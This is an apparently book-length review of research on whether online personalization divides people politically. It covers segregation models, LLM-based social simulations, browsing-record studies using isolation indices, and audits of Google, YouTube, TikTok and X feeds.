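*Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?* (Rosenblat and Mobius, 2004) found a similar disagreement between measures among real people, using papers that economists coauthored in eight leading journals. A potential project with an American partner more than 200 kilometers away was about 30% more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s. A project with a partner from a dissimilar field was about 20% less likely to go ahead, although this estimate was statistically weaker. Yet the average chain of coauthors connecting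 two economists became 7% to 18.5% shorter, even after adjusting for the general growth in joint papers. A few links between distant groups can carry news quickly across a network even as its groups separate.

This is good evidence that the mechanism operates. Email, fax machines and cheaper calls and flights gave these economists a wider choice of partners, and they chose without a recommendation algorithm. But they were sorting themselves by research field, in a profession that rewards specialization, so their choices are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary people want to sort themselves by politics.

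### Division without personalization

In 1971, Thomas Schelling published a model of housing in which people of two types live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbors are like them. Even if everyone is content with 30% similar neighbors, the grid ends up almost completely segregated. Each move changes the mix in both the old and new neighborhoods, which can lead someone else to move.

*Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) applied the idea to online groups. Its simulation scatters 100 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, across 20 communities. At each step, one agent meets ten others from its community and moves to a random new community if too few of them agree with it. The communities became almost completely uniform once agents required about 12% agreement, which means at least two of the ten agents they met.

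The difference between requiring one ally and requiring two explains the sudden change. In an evenly mixed community, the chance of meeting no allies among ten people is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance of meeting one or none is 11/1,024, about eleven times as high. As agents leave, their former allies become more outnumbered and therefore more likely to leave too.

Despite the paper's title, these agents do prefer similar company, though only weakly. The communities also average only five members. In a group of exactly five, chance alone produces a split of five to none or four to one 37.5% of the time, so many communities are lopsided before any agent moves.

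Törnberg does not expect the same cascade on services such as X or Facebook, where unfollowing someone has little effect on other users. On forums and in chat groups, personalization might even keep communities mixed. If a feed showed members of a minority more posts they agreed with, they would see a narrower range of posts but have less reason to leave.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a social network of 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, with personas drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could post about news headlines, repost and follow one another. The paper measured how far they divided by party with the *E–I index*, which subtracts the number of links within parties from the number between them and divides by the total. The index averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of links crossed party lines.

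Larooij and Törnberg describe the division in their model as arising without recommendation algorithms, but the basic version ranked some posts by popularity. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half consisted of popular posts by strangers. The ranking was not personalized, because a post's popularity was the same for every user. When they replaced the popular posts with the newest ones, the parties were no less separated. Showing users more posts from the other party also made little difference.

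Much of the division came from the personas, the descriptions given to the language models of the users they simulated. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) used the same platform and changed only these descriptions. The full personas included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", along with lists of politicians and groups the user loved or hated. With these personas, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean before the users had interacted, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Almost no links formed between the parties.

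Michailidis and colleagues then removed the lists, party labels and past votes from the personas, but kept people's ideology and the issues they cared about. Cross-party links rose to near the 21.5% that other researchers had found among American legislators on Twitter. They suspect surveys are part of the problem, because a survey records that someone dislikes a politician but not how often that person thinks about it, and a language model may treat the answer as an instruction for every decision. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures they checked, so the less divided network is not a reliable estimate either. The 2025 simulation still shows that a network can divide without personalization, but its users were far more partisan than the people they represented.

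### When the recommender changes the path

Personalization has a larger role in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), which models 500 agents with opinions between −1 and 1. At each step, agents read ten recommended posts along with posts from accounts they follow, then move their opinion toward the average of the posts within 0.45 of it. Sometimes they also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

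An opinion-based recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, while a contact-based one picks posts by people who follow many of the same accounts. When agents changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable rates, the network tended to split before opinions did under the opinion-based recommender. A survey of opinions taken partway through could therefore find little polarization in a network that had already split. Under the contact-based recommender, opinions more often split first.

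In the model, division does not require personalization, because both sequences also appear when the system recommends posts at random. The opinion-based recommender tended to reduce temporary polarization in societies that eventually reached agreement. Networks that separated first almost always ended in consensus without reposting, but many ended in lasting disagreement with it. Zhao and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to data from a real platform, so nobody knows which of these cases resembles X or TikTok.

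### From possible to probable

These models show that several mechanisms can divide a community. They also show things that are hard to see without a model, such as how slight a preference for similar company is enough to cause division. They do not measure how many people have that preference, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of the division. They also cannot be used to estimate when it would happen. In Törnberg's simulation, for example, each step is one agent's decision to stay or leave, and the model does not specify how many months or years 100,000 such decisions would take.

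Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson assumed that chance encounters would become rarer as people gained control over their contacts. They had good evidence for this at the time, including a finding by American judges in June 1996 that internet users "seldom encounter content 'by accident'". This fairly described a web on which people typed in addresses and ran searches, but it stopped being true once feeds began to fill half the screen with posts by strangers.

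Yet people sometimes remember the mechanism without its conditions. Törnberg cites the 1996 version of the cyberbalkans paper for one of several terms describing politically uniform online spaces, although the paper's model can produce either mixing or separation.

One probable reason is that each step of the argument is easy to accept. People like agreeable company, the internet makes it easier to find, and time spent with one group leaves less for others. A reader who accepts all this may regard the strength of people's preferences as a detail, although in the model it determines whether the population divides at all. Vivid examples, such as the militia groups, may have added to the impression. Estimating how likely division was would have required data on how narrow people's tastes were and how mixed their surroundings had been. Iyengar's experiment with the campaign disc provided some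 data on tastes, and it found only a slight preference for one's own side.

### Can models capture what short experiments miss?

One defense of models is that they can include slow changes that a few months of testing would miss. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of the language app Duolingo. If longtime users stopped for a week, they would hardly become less fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, taking people off an algorithmic feed may not undo the effects of years of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the one-way effect in the X experiment as an example.

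Effects can also spread from person to person. In a Facebook experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, a message about voting produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than 80% of the total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such problems usually make experimental estimates too small, and they recommend longer studies, experiments on whole groups and simulations.

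Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that short experiments leave the long-run effect unknown, but that doesn't show the effect is large. They acknowledge that feedback can also weaken a trend. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson noted that people might tire of a narrow subject and broaden their interests again. In a simulation, division will grow if people leave when they are outnumbered, but it may shrink if agreement bores them. Simulations can include slow feedback, but researchers still have to measure its direction and strength.

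*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which a major short-video platform temporarily boosted some of its content. People used the service more, and the increase continued after the boost ended. The experiment measured how much people used the service, not their politics, but modelers could use a measured effect of this kind in place of a guess. If slow feedback has been separating people politically for two decades, the separation should also be visible in records of what they read and watch.

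## Records of what people read and watch

In 2001, Sunstein feared a country where liberals would be "watching and reading mostly or only liberals" and conservatives would do the same with conservatives. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010, final version 2011), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro checked this against records of behavior by comparing the audiences of 119 American news and opinion websites with those of newspapers, magazines and television. Their 2009 website data came from comScore, a company that monitors volunteers' browsing and had asked roughly 12,000 of them about their politics.

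### The isolation index

Gentzkow and Shapiro borrowed a measure from research on racial segregation. The *isolation index* is how much more conservative the audiences of conservatives' news sources are than those of liberals' sources, in percentage points. If site $j$ gets $c_j$ visits from conservatives and $l_j$ from liberals, and $C$ and $L$ are the totals for all sites, the index is

$$I = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{C}\cdot\frac{c_j}{c_j+l_j} \;-\; \sum_j \frac{l_j}{L}\cdot\frac{c_j}{c_j+l_j}.$$

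Suppose there are only two news sites, the Eagle and the Herald, with 100 visits each. Conservatives make 60% of the visits to the Eagle and 40% to the Herald, and liberals make the rest. The average conservative visit is to a site whose audience is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% conservative. For liberals the figure is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. The index is the difference, 4 points. It would be 0 if both sites had the same mix of visitors and 100 if liberals and conservatives never visited the same site.

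A small index value can reflect a sizable difference between audiences. In this two-site example, the index is the square of the gap between the audiences, so a gap of 0.2 gives 0.04. Audiences that split 80/20 and 20/80 have a gap of 0.6, which gives 0.36.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's results were:

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
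| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| **Online news** | **7.5** |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Clubs, schools and places of worship | 14.5 |
| Coworkers | 16.8 |
| Neighbors | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| People one trusts | 30.3 |

Online news was more segregated than most older media, but less than national newspapers and far less than daily life. In the two-site example, 7.5 points would mean that one site's audience split about 64/36 and the other's 36/64. The comparison with daily life is rough because it relies on a 2006 survey in which people counted only the acquaintances they thought were *strongly* liberal or conservative.

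One reason for the low figure was that four large sites, led by Yahoo! News, took more than half of all visits, and their audiences were mixed. Another was that people who visited extreme sites read a lot of news of all kinds. Visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. Visitors to Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, were twice as likely to have visited it as visitors to Yahoo! News. These readers may have gone to nytimes.com to find something to be angry about, and Gentzkow and Shapiro stressed that their data did not cover how readers interpreted the news.

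"Ideological Segregation Online and Offline," by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, found no sign that segregation was growing. Its index of online segregation was 7.5 in 2009, compared with about 12 in 2006 and 2007 and 14.3 in 2004, though the earlier figures come from rougher data. This counts against Sunstein's version of the forecast, in which people use the web to avoid views they disagree with. It hardly tests Pariser's version, because few people had personalized news yet. In a 2008 Pew survey, 64% of those who read news online said they never used portal pages, such as iGoogle, that could include customized news.

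Gentzkow and Shapiro expected low segregation to last, partly because tailoring stories to a point of view was expensive. They wrote that no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. Language models can now do this in seconds, so this reason no longer holds.

### Farther apart but more mixed

By 2013 many readers were reaching articles through Facebook, Twitter and search engines. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) examined three months of browsing from that spring. The researchers began with 1.2 million American users of the Bing Toolbar, a browser add-on, and kept the 50,383 who had read at least ten serious news articles and two opinion pieces.

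They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax among the most popular outlets. A user's score was the typical score of the outlets that user read. Segregation was the typical distance between the scores of two users picked at random. Overall it came to 0.11, the gap between ABC News and Fox News, but it depended on how people reached the articles:

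| Route to the article | Distance, news | Distance, opinion | Share of news reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct visit to a news site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% |
| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% |

People who reached articles through search and social media were further apart politically in what they read, especially in opinion pieces, than people who went straight to a news site. They also read more from the other side. Both can be true because the distance is measured between people's averages, so it can be large even when each person's reading is varied enough to include the other side.

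Suppose a liberal and a conservative each visit one mildly partisan site directly, the liberal's scored 0.45 and the conservative's 0.55. They are 0.10 apart, and neither reads the other side. On social media, the liberal reads eight articles from an outlet scored 0.35 and two from an outlet scored 0.60, for an average of 0.40. The conservative reads eight from an outlet scored 0.65 and two from an outlet scored 0.40, for an average of 0.60. They are now 0.20 apart, twice as far as before, although each gets a fifth of their articles from the other side.

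Flaxman and colleagues found that users who leaned clearly to one side got less than 5% of their partisan reading from the other side. They concluded that, by this standard, nearly all the users they studied were in echo chambers. But they attributed this mainly to direct visits to news sites rather than to search or social media, since 78% of users got most of their news from a single publication.

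The results do not show why search and social media were associated with higher segregation. Ranking could have caused it, but so could the politics of users' friends or the links users chose to click. Search wording could also matter, since someone who types "obamacare" may get different pages from someone who types "health care reform". Google News is evidence against ranking as the general explanation, because it personalized its results and had the lowest segregation of the four.

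### Twitter compared with the neighborhood

Most studies of online echo chambers have no offline comparison. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, provided one by matching Twitter accounts, by name and place, to the registration records of 180 million American voters. They dropped every ambiguous match, which left nearly a million users.

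For each user, the researchers calculated what share of the 1,000 nearest voters belonged to the user's own party, using statistical estimates for voters with no recorded party. They did the same for the accounts the user followed, inferring each account's politics from the politicians and political organizations it followed. The table gives these own-party shares, which are not on the same scale as the isolation index. A tenth of users have shares below the value in the first column, and a tenth have shares above the value in the last.

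| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, neighbors | 42% | 71% | 93% |
| Democrats, Twitter | 36% | 66% | 86% |
| Republicans, neighbors | 31% | 57% | 77% |
| Republicans, Twitter | 20% | 51% | 88% |

The typical user of either party had a slightly more politically mixed circle on Twitter than in their neighborhood. The typical Republican followed almost as many accounts outside the party as inside it. The main exception was Republicans over 60, whose circles were more like-minded on Twitter than in their neighborhoods.

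For Republicans, the shares also vary more on Twitter than at home, which the median alone doesn't show. For a tenth of them, at least 88% of the accounts they followed were Republican, while for another tenth, at most 20% were. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model allows for such a split when tastes differ.

The own-party share differs by only five or six points between neighborhoods and Twitter networks, and the counting method may explain part of that gap. Accounts in the political middle were assigned to neither party, which lowers the own-party share on Twitter. Living near someone is also different from talking to them, although in a survey of 2,270 people the politics of respondents' neighbors closely tracked those of their friends and coworkers. Brown and colleagues collected the lists of followed accounts in February 2023, so the data describe Twitter just after Elon Musk bought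 it. The lists show whom people chose to follow, but not which posts the ranking system showed them.

### From friends' posts to clicks

Researchers need a platform's internal logs to see what ranking adds. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic had Facebook's logs because they worked for the company. For *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), they followed political and other serious news through the platform for six months from July 2014, using data on 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. At each stage they measured how much of the news was *cross-cutting*, meaning shared mostly by people on the other side.

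| Share of news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21.5% | about 30% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the relative reductions that Bakshy and colleagues reported, treating every story as belonging to one side or the other.)

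For liberals, most of the narrowing happened before the algorithm ranked anything, because their friends shared so little from the other side. Ranking then made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than an agreeable one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Among the stories the feed showed them, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

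Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Their results support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more of this material than their own choices about what to click. Choices and algorithms were also not independent, because the ranking took account of which sites a user had clicked on before, and Facebook suggested friends as well as posts. Solomon Messing later acknowledged that the conclusion had left out the possible influence of friend recommendations.

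Still, the result shows a small filter bubble on Facebook in 2014. Pariser said conservatives had vanished from his feed, but among these users, ranking removed about one cross-cutting story in twelve for liberals and one in twenty for conservatives.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study of the 2020 election, found a sharper ideological divide. It used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in their feeds with what did appear and what they engaged with. Segregation was already high in the news that could have appeared, and it rose at each step. Misinformation was concentrated in a large body of news read almost only by conservatives, which had no liberal counterpart of similar size.

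### Same site, different articles

A week after the study came out, Messing, who had left Facebook in 2020, disputed one part of this in a post called *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The objection concerns what counts as a source. Researchers can treat everything on youtube.com as one source or treat each video separately.

Measuring by article instead of by site can change the result substantially. For example, a newspaper with equal numbers of liberal and conservative readers would have an isolation index of zero measured by site. But if it published two columnists, and conservatives made up 80% of one's readers and 20% of the other's, its index measured by article would be 36 points.

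According to Messing, the 2023 data showed that segregation rose after Facebook ranked the posts when measured by site, but not, on average, when measured by individual link. Link-level segregation rose slightly for links from users and Pages and fell for links in groups. Messing suggested that the site-level increase could be an illusion. YouTube carries videos from the far left and the far right, so it looks like a moderate source when measured by site. If the feed showed fewer YouTube links for some unrelated reason, site-level segregation would rise even if nobody saw more agreeable material.

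However, segregation was much higher at both stages when measured by individual link. Messing's argument therefore weakens the case that ranking caused the narrowing (link 3) but strengthens the case that the narrowing occurred (link 2). It also means the earlier browsing studies, which all scored whole sites, probably understated how much liberals and conservatives differed in what they read.

In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2024) measured the slant of individual articles. They had experts rate 4,500 articles, trained a language model on the ratings, and used it to score about a million articles that the top 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 65% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. On Facebook, the average article that conservatives read was further to the right than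 the average article that liberals read, by one and a half times the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average article on foxnews.com. Scoring each article by its outlet would have understated that gap by about a third.

Their method also avoids a weakness of the isolation index, which measures whether people read different things but not whether those things disagree. If Democrats in Boston and Republicans in Dallas each read neutral reports about their own city council, the index would be high even though nobody read anything slanted.

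Braghieri and colleagues found that what the feed showed people could account for 88% of the gap, leaving little to be explained by what they chose to click. The feed also reflects the friends people have and the Pages they follow, so this finding does not prove there was a filter bubble. By a rough calculation, feeds that only repeated what friends shared would have produced about half of the polarization in what people saw. The other half came from followed Pages, ranking and anything else that shapes a feed, and the calculation did not separate these influences.

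Gentzkow and Shapiro anticipated this problem and tried to check for it indirectly. They reasoned that on days with one overwhelming story, liberals and conservatives must mostly be reading about the same event, so differences in the topics they pick within a site should matter less. Segregation between sites was lower than usual on election day in 2008 and on the day of the Virginia Tech shooting in 2007. This was reassuring about the topics people read, but it couldn't show whether liberals and conservatives were reading columns that took opposite sides on the same event.

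Averages over all news understate how much people separate by ideology when they read about politics, because most of what news sites publish is about sport, weather, crime and celebrities, which give people little reason to avoid the other side. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* separated political articles from the rest in the 2019 browsing of more than 7,000 people in the United States and five European countries. For nonpolitical news, counting any visit over three seconds, the isolation index was low in all six countries. For political articles that Americans kept open for at least two minutes, it approached 30 points, a level that segregation researchers traditionally take as a sign of enclaves. American conservatives came closest to an echo chamber, and many relied heavily on Fox News or sites further to the right.

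The 7.5-point figure from 2009 is therefore no reason for reassurance about political news today. The samples and methods differ too much to tell how much of the rise from 7.5 to nearly 30 points comes from a change in behavior and how much from more precise measurement.

### How many people live in echo chambers

The number of people with one-sided news diets depends on how one-sided a person's news has to be, and for how long. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) varied the definition in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. They used the ratings company Nielsen's records of television viewing and computer browsing from 2016 to 2019, which covered about 85,000 television viewers and 60,000 web users each month.

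Under the study's lenient definition, a person was *partisan-segregated* in any month when they spent at least half of their news time on sources on one side. The television sources were CNN and MSNBC on the left and Fox News on the right. In an average month, 17.1% of American adults met this definition through television and 4.2% through the web. Under the strictest definition, which required three quarters of news time and no longer counted CNN as left-wing, the figures fell to about 9% for television and 1% for the web.

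Few people kept a partisan news diet for long. About one in four such diets lasted six months on television, compared with one in twenty online. Muise and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the population were in long-lasting echo chambers on television.

These figures differ from Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that cable news was less segregated than online news because the two studies measured segregation differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro's isolation index depends on the mix of people in each outlet's audience, and around 2008 a fifth of the Fox News audience was liberal, which kept the index low. Muise and colleagues looked at what each person watched, so they counted a conservative who watched only Fox News as segregated, since that person got one-sided news however many liberals were also watching.

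The low online figure could also mislead because it is a share of all adults, including the many who read hardly any news online. In the 2019 browsing data, news made up only 0.8% of Americans' website visits, and at least half of the participants in each country never spent two minutes on a single political article. The 50,383 active readers whom Flaxman and colleagues studied were 4% of their original sample. Nearly all of those readers could be in echo chambers while the great majority of the public was not. That majority mostly doesn't encounter politics while browsing, which is a different problem from hearing only one side.

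None of these browsing studies fully records what people see on their phones or the political videos they watch on YouTube or TikTok. Muise and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that news reading on phones resembles news reading on computers, but that work predates the rise of short video. By 2023 about half of American adults said they got news from social media often or sometimes, so the 6% of news reading that came through social media in 2013 is not a reliable estimate of today's share.

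Americans spent about five times as much time on television news as on online news, according to research cited in *The diminishing state of shared reality* (2023). Between 2016 and 2019, the total audience for television news shrank while the partisan part of its audience grew. But demand for cable news later fell sharply after an election, and the same paper found that in 2023 more people still relied on the broadcast networks than on cable.

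People with one-sided news diets also consume far more news than everyone else. Online, the most partisan groups in the Nielsen data made up 6% of Americans but accounted for 28% of the time spent on news. On television, they made up 21% of Americans and accounted for 64% of the time. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021) cites a similar 2018 finding by Guess that a small group of very active partisans accounted for much of the traffic to slanted websites. An average over all users therefore understates how one-sided news consumption is among the people who follow politics most closely.

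Partisan-segregated television viewers can matter in elections. Muise and colleagues estimated that they cast around 16% of the votes in the 2020 presidential election, assuming they voted at about the same rate as their online counterparts. Fox News and MSNBC show every viewer the same program, so personalization did not select what those voters watched.

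## Audits of what search engines and feeds show

Browsing records show what people read, but not what the same service would have shown someone else. They therefore don't show how heavily services tailor content (link 1) or how much of any narrowing comes from the algorithm rather than the user (link 3). Audits can measure both for a particular service at a particular time. Google was an obvious place to start because Pariser's best-known examples came from its search results.

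### How an audit isolates personalization

Two people who search for the same words can get different results for reasons unrelated to their interests. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several. Search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centers may hold slightly different versions, and they test changes on only some users. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" from Boston and then immediately for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google listed the chain's stores in Hawaii along with the one in Boston. This effect disappeared after about ten minutes.

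They ran their audit in late 2012 and early 2013, and it worked like this:

1. They paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run 80 set searches through a server that recorded the results.
2. Whenever a participant searched, two new accounts with almost no history ran the same search at the same moment, and the server sent all three searches to the same address at the search company.
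3. They compared the participant's results with those of the new accounts, position by position, and then compared the two new accounts with each other.

The two new accounts were alike, so any difference between them was random variation. Subtracting it leaves the part that comes from personalization:

$$\text{personalization} = D(\text{participant}, \text{new account}) - D(\text{new account}, \text{new account}),$$

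where $D$ is the share of positions that hold different results. Suppose a participant's page differs from a new account's in 20% of positions, while the two new accounts differ from each other in 8%. Personalization then accounts for 12 points, and someone who skipped the second comparison would have reported 20. The real averages were 11.7 points on Google and 15.8 on Bing.

### What Google personalized

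About one Google result in nine differed because of who was searching, and results near the top of the page differed less than those further down. The ten most personalized searches on Google were mostly company names, such as Gap and Home Depot, but also included "greece" and "human rights". Bing's ten included "tax cuts", "job creation" and "abortion". Hannák and colleagues read the Google pages that differed most and found that location explained most of the differences, as when people looking for a chain store got the branches near them.

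The researchers created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as age, gender, browser or past searches, and had them run 120 searches a day for a month. Only the user's location and whether they were logged in made a measurable difference. Moving to another state typically changed one result in ten. Logging in to Google changed the order of the results but not which ones appeared.

One of these tests came close to Pariser's idea of a search engine that learns a person's politics. Ten accounts on Google and ten on Bing ran news searches 24 times a day, and each always clicked on one particular news site if it appeared, such as foxnews.com. After 30 days and up to 720 clicks, neither search engine ranked that site noticeably higher for the account that kept clicking on it.

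Pariser's comparison of two friends' results for "Egypt" in early 2011 had none of these controls, so location, timing or random variation could have produced the difference. Hannák and colleagues cannot say what Google did in 2011, because search companies keep changing their systems. They also call their figure a lower bound, and a month of artificial clicks is much less than the years of history real users had built up. But if Google had been sorting news by political taste as strongly as Pariser's examples suggested, such a one-sided account should have received different results from other accounts.

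### What people searched for and what they clicked

A set list of queries leaves out one way in which people influence their results, which is the wording of the search. Robertson and colleagues recorded the pages that Google showed volunteers in everyday use, 276 of them in 2018 and 459 in 2020. On their scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the news of strong Republicans and that of strong Democrats was:

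| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed is only a little wider than the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Much of it came from users' age and the search terms they chose. Strong Republicans clicked on more right-leaning results than independents did, even after the researchers accounted for search terms. This selective exposure was larger than any effect Google added. Like the browsing studies, this one scored whole sites, so it would have missed differences between articles on the same site.

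Google may even have broadened people's reading. Ulloa and Kacperski (2022), in *Search engine effects on news consumption*, tracked 280 people for about two months in 2021. Without Google, the average participant visited about nine news sites and made 88% of their news visits to their favorite three. Google Search added only 2% to the number of visits but almost three new sites per person. It also brought the sites more politically mixed audiences. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the average variance among a site's visitors was 2.9 for visits made without Google and 3.6 for visits through Google Search.

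That comparison is between searching and not searching, so it doesn't show what an unpersonalized Google would have done. A personalized search engine could lead people to a narrower range of sources than an unpersonalized one would, but still a broader range than they visit out of habit. The comparison is evidence against the idea that relying on Google confined people to their favorite sources. Participants were no more likely to click on a result from a site they often visited than on one from an unfamiliar site. A result's position on the page mattered far more.

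In *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), Lai and Luczak-Roesch reached a less favorable conclusion about personalization, which they found may hide up to 20% of the relevant information. In their study, 30 public officials in New Zealand each ran two work-related searches on their own computers. The researchers repeated every search on a virtual computer with no history, and again through Startpage, which passes on Google results without identifying the user, using the Tor network to hide where the search came from. The officials then rated the top ten results from each version.

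The study's design can't support so strong a conclusion. None of the three searches duplicated another, so there was no measure of random variation to subtract. Tor also makes a search appear to come from somewhere else, often another country, and location had the most influence on Google's results in the earlier audit. Any list of ten results also leaves out something useful that another list of ten includes. When the same link appeared in two lists, the officials contradicted their own rating of its relevance 16% to 20% of the time, a rate about as large as the effect itself. The study does raise a possibility that the political audits don't address, which is that an official could miss a useful document with no political slant.

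Most of this evidence is several years old. The audits also tested lists of links, so their results may not apply to chatbot answers.

### YouTube and the question of who is choosing

By the late 2010s, people were more worried about YouTube than about Google Search. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" because she thought its "Up Next" feature led viewers to ever more extreme versions of whatever they had started with. Pariser's fear had been different, that a service would give people more of the same. According to *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalization, an early audit supported Tufekci by finding that YouTube's recommendations often led from milder "alt-lite" channels to "alt-right" ones.

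Later audits reached different conclusions. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) summarizes two from 2023. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommended videos that matched the politics of partisan test accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its recommendations could pull accounts away from extreme videos, and that they leaned left even for an account that had watched nothing. YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, so audits from before and after that date tested different systems.

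Audits that use test accounts also can't show how many real viewers behave like those accounts, or what those viewers would have watched without recommendations. If a programmed viewer watches only right-wing videos and then gets right-wing recommendations, the audit shows only how YouTube responds to such a viewer. According to the brief description in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this problem by modeling some bots on real users and comparing them with bots that did not share those users' choices.

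Hosseinmardi and colleagues had pairs of bots watch the same videos as a real person. One bot then watched whatever that person watched next, while the other picked only from the recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than those that copied real people, which suggests that people's own choices made the difference. Other studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites. For YouTube after 2019, the evidence on link 3 therefore points toward viewers' own choices.

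A newer concern is that YouTube might learn about people from what they read elsewhere, since Google's trackers are on most websites. Chouaki and colleagues used 100 test accounts to open news articles, then collected the videos recommended on YouTube's home page. After the visits, the videos resembled known false claims slightly more in Chrome, which allows tracking, but not in Brave, which blocks it. The increase in Chrome was 0.0134 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. The result is preliminary and the effect is tiny. The measure also compares wording, so a video that debunks a false claim could score as high as one that repeats it. The researchers have not yet measured whether the videos' political balance changed.

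### TikTok tailors quickly, but not evenly

The clearest recent evidence of heavy tailoring comes from TikTok. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 64 test accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026. Each account spent a day searching for videos on its assigned topic and then scrolled through its feed for nine or fifteen days. A language model classified every video as matching the account's interests or not, based on the video's description and transcript. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and it skipped the rest.

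TikTok adapted strongly to what the accounts liked, but the result depended on the topic. Accounts interested in vaccines or climate change drifted toward neutral videos, which in this audit were about cooking, while accounts interested in US politics kept getting political videos. The feeds also generally favored the side an account had taken, as Pariser's forecast implies. The political feeds also drifted to the left, possibly because of events in the United States at the time. Pecher and colleagues describe an earlier audit, from the 2024 election, in which TikTok instead pushed accounts toward right-leaning videos, even accounts that had started with left-leaning ones.

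Few people are as consistent as these accounts, which engaged with every agreeable video and never lingered on anything else. Another audit suggests that this difference matters. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching large numbers of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos did not produce meaningful political personalization, so the researchers had to make the test accounts search actively as well. TikTok can evidently build a one-sided political feed for someone who signals that preference in every available way, but how often it does so for ordinary users is still unclear.

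A political slant can also exist without personalization. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that the default feed on X showed more content from the far-right AfD than from other parties, partly because such posts attracted so much engagement. A French audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), used bots with no viewing history to study YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 presidential campaign. Such bots can reveal a slant in what YouTube shows newcomers, but not a filter bubble, because YouTube has almost no data on them. If a service shifts everyone's feed in the same direction, people may see more posts in common.

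### Feeds that select for anger

Studies of feeds ranked by predicted engagement found something few of the early forecasters had considered. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in mixed order, which allowed the researchers to compare each person's ratings of the two sets.

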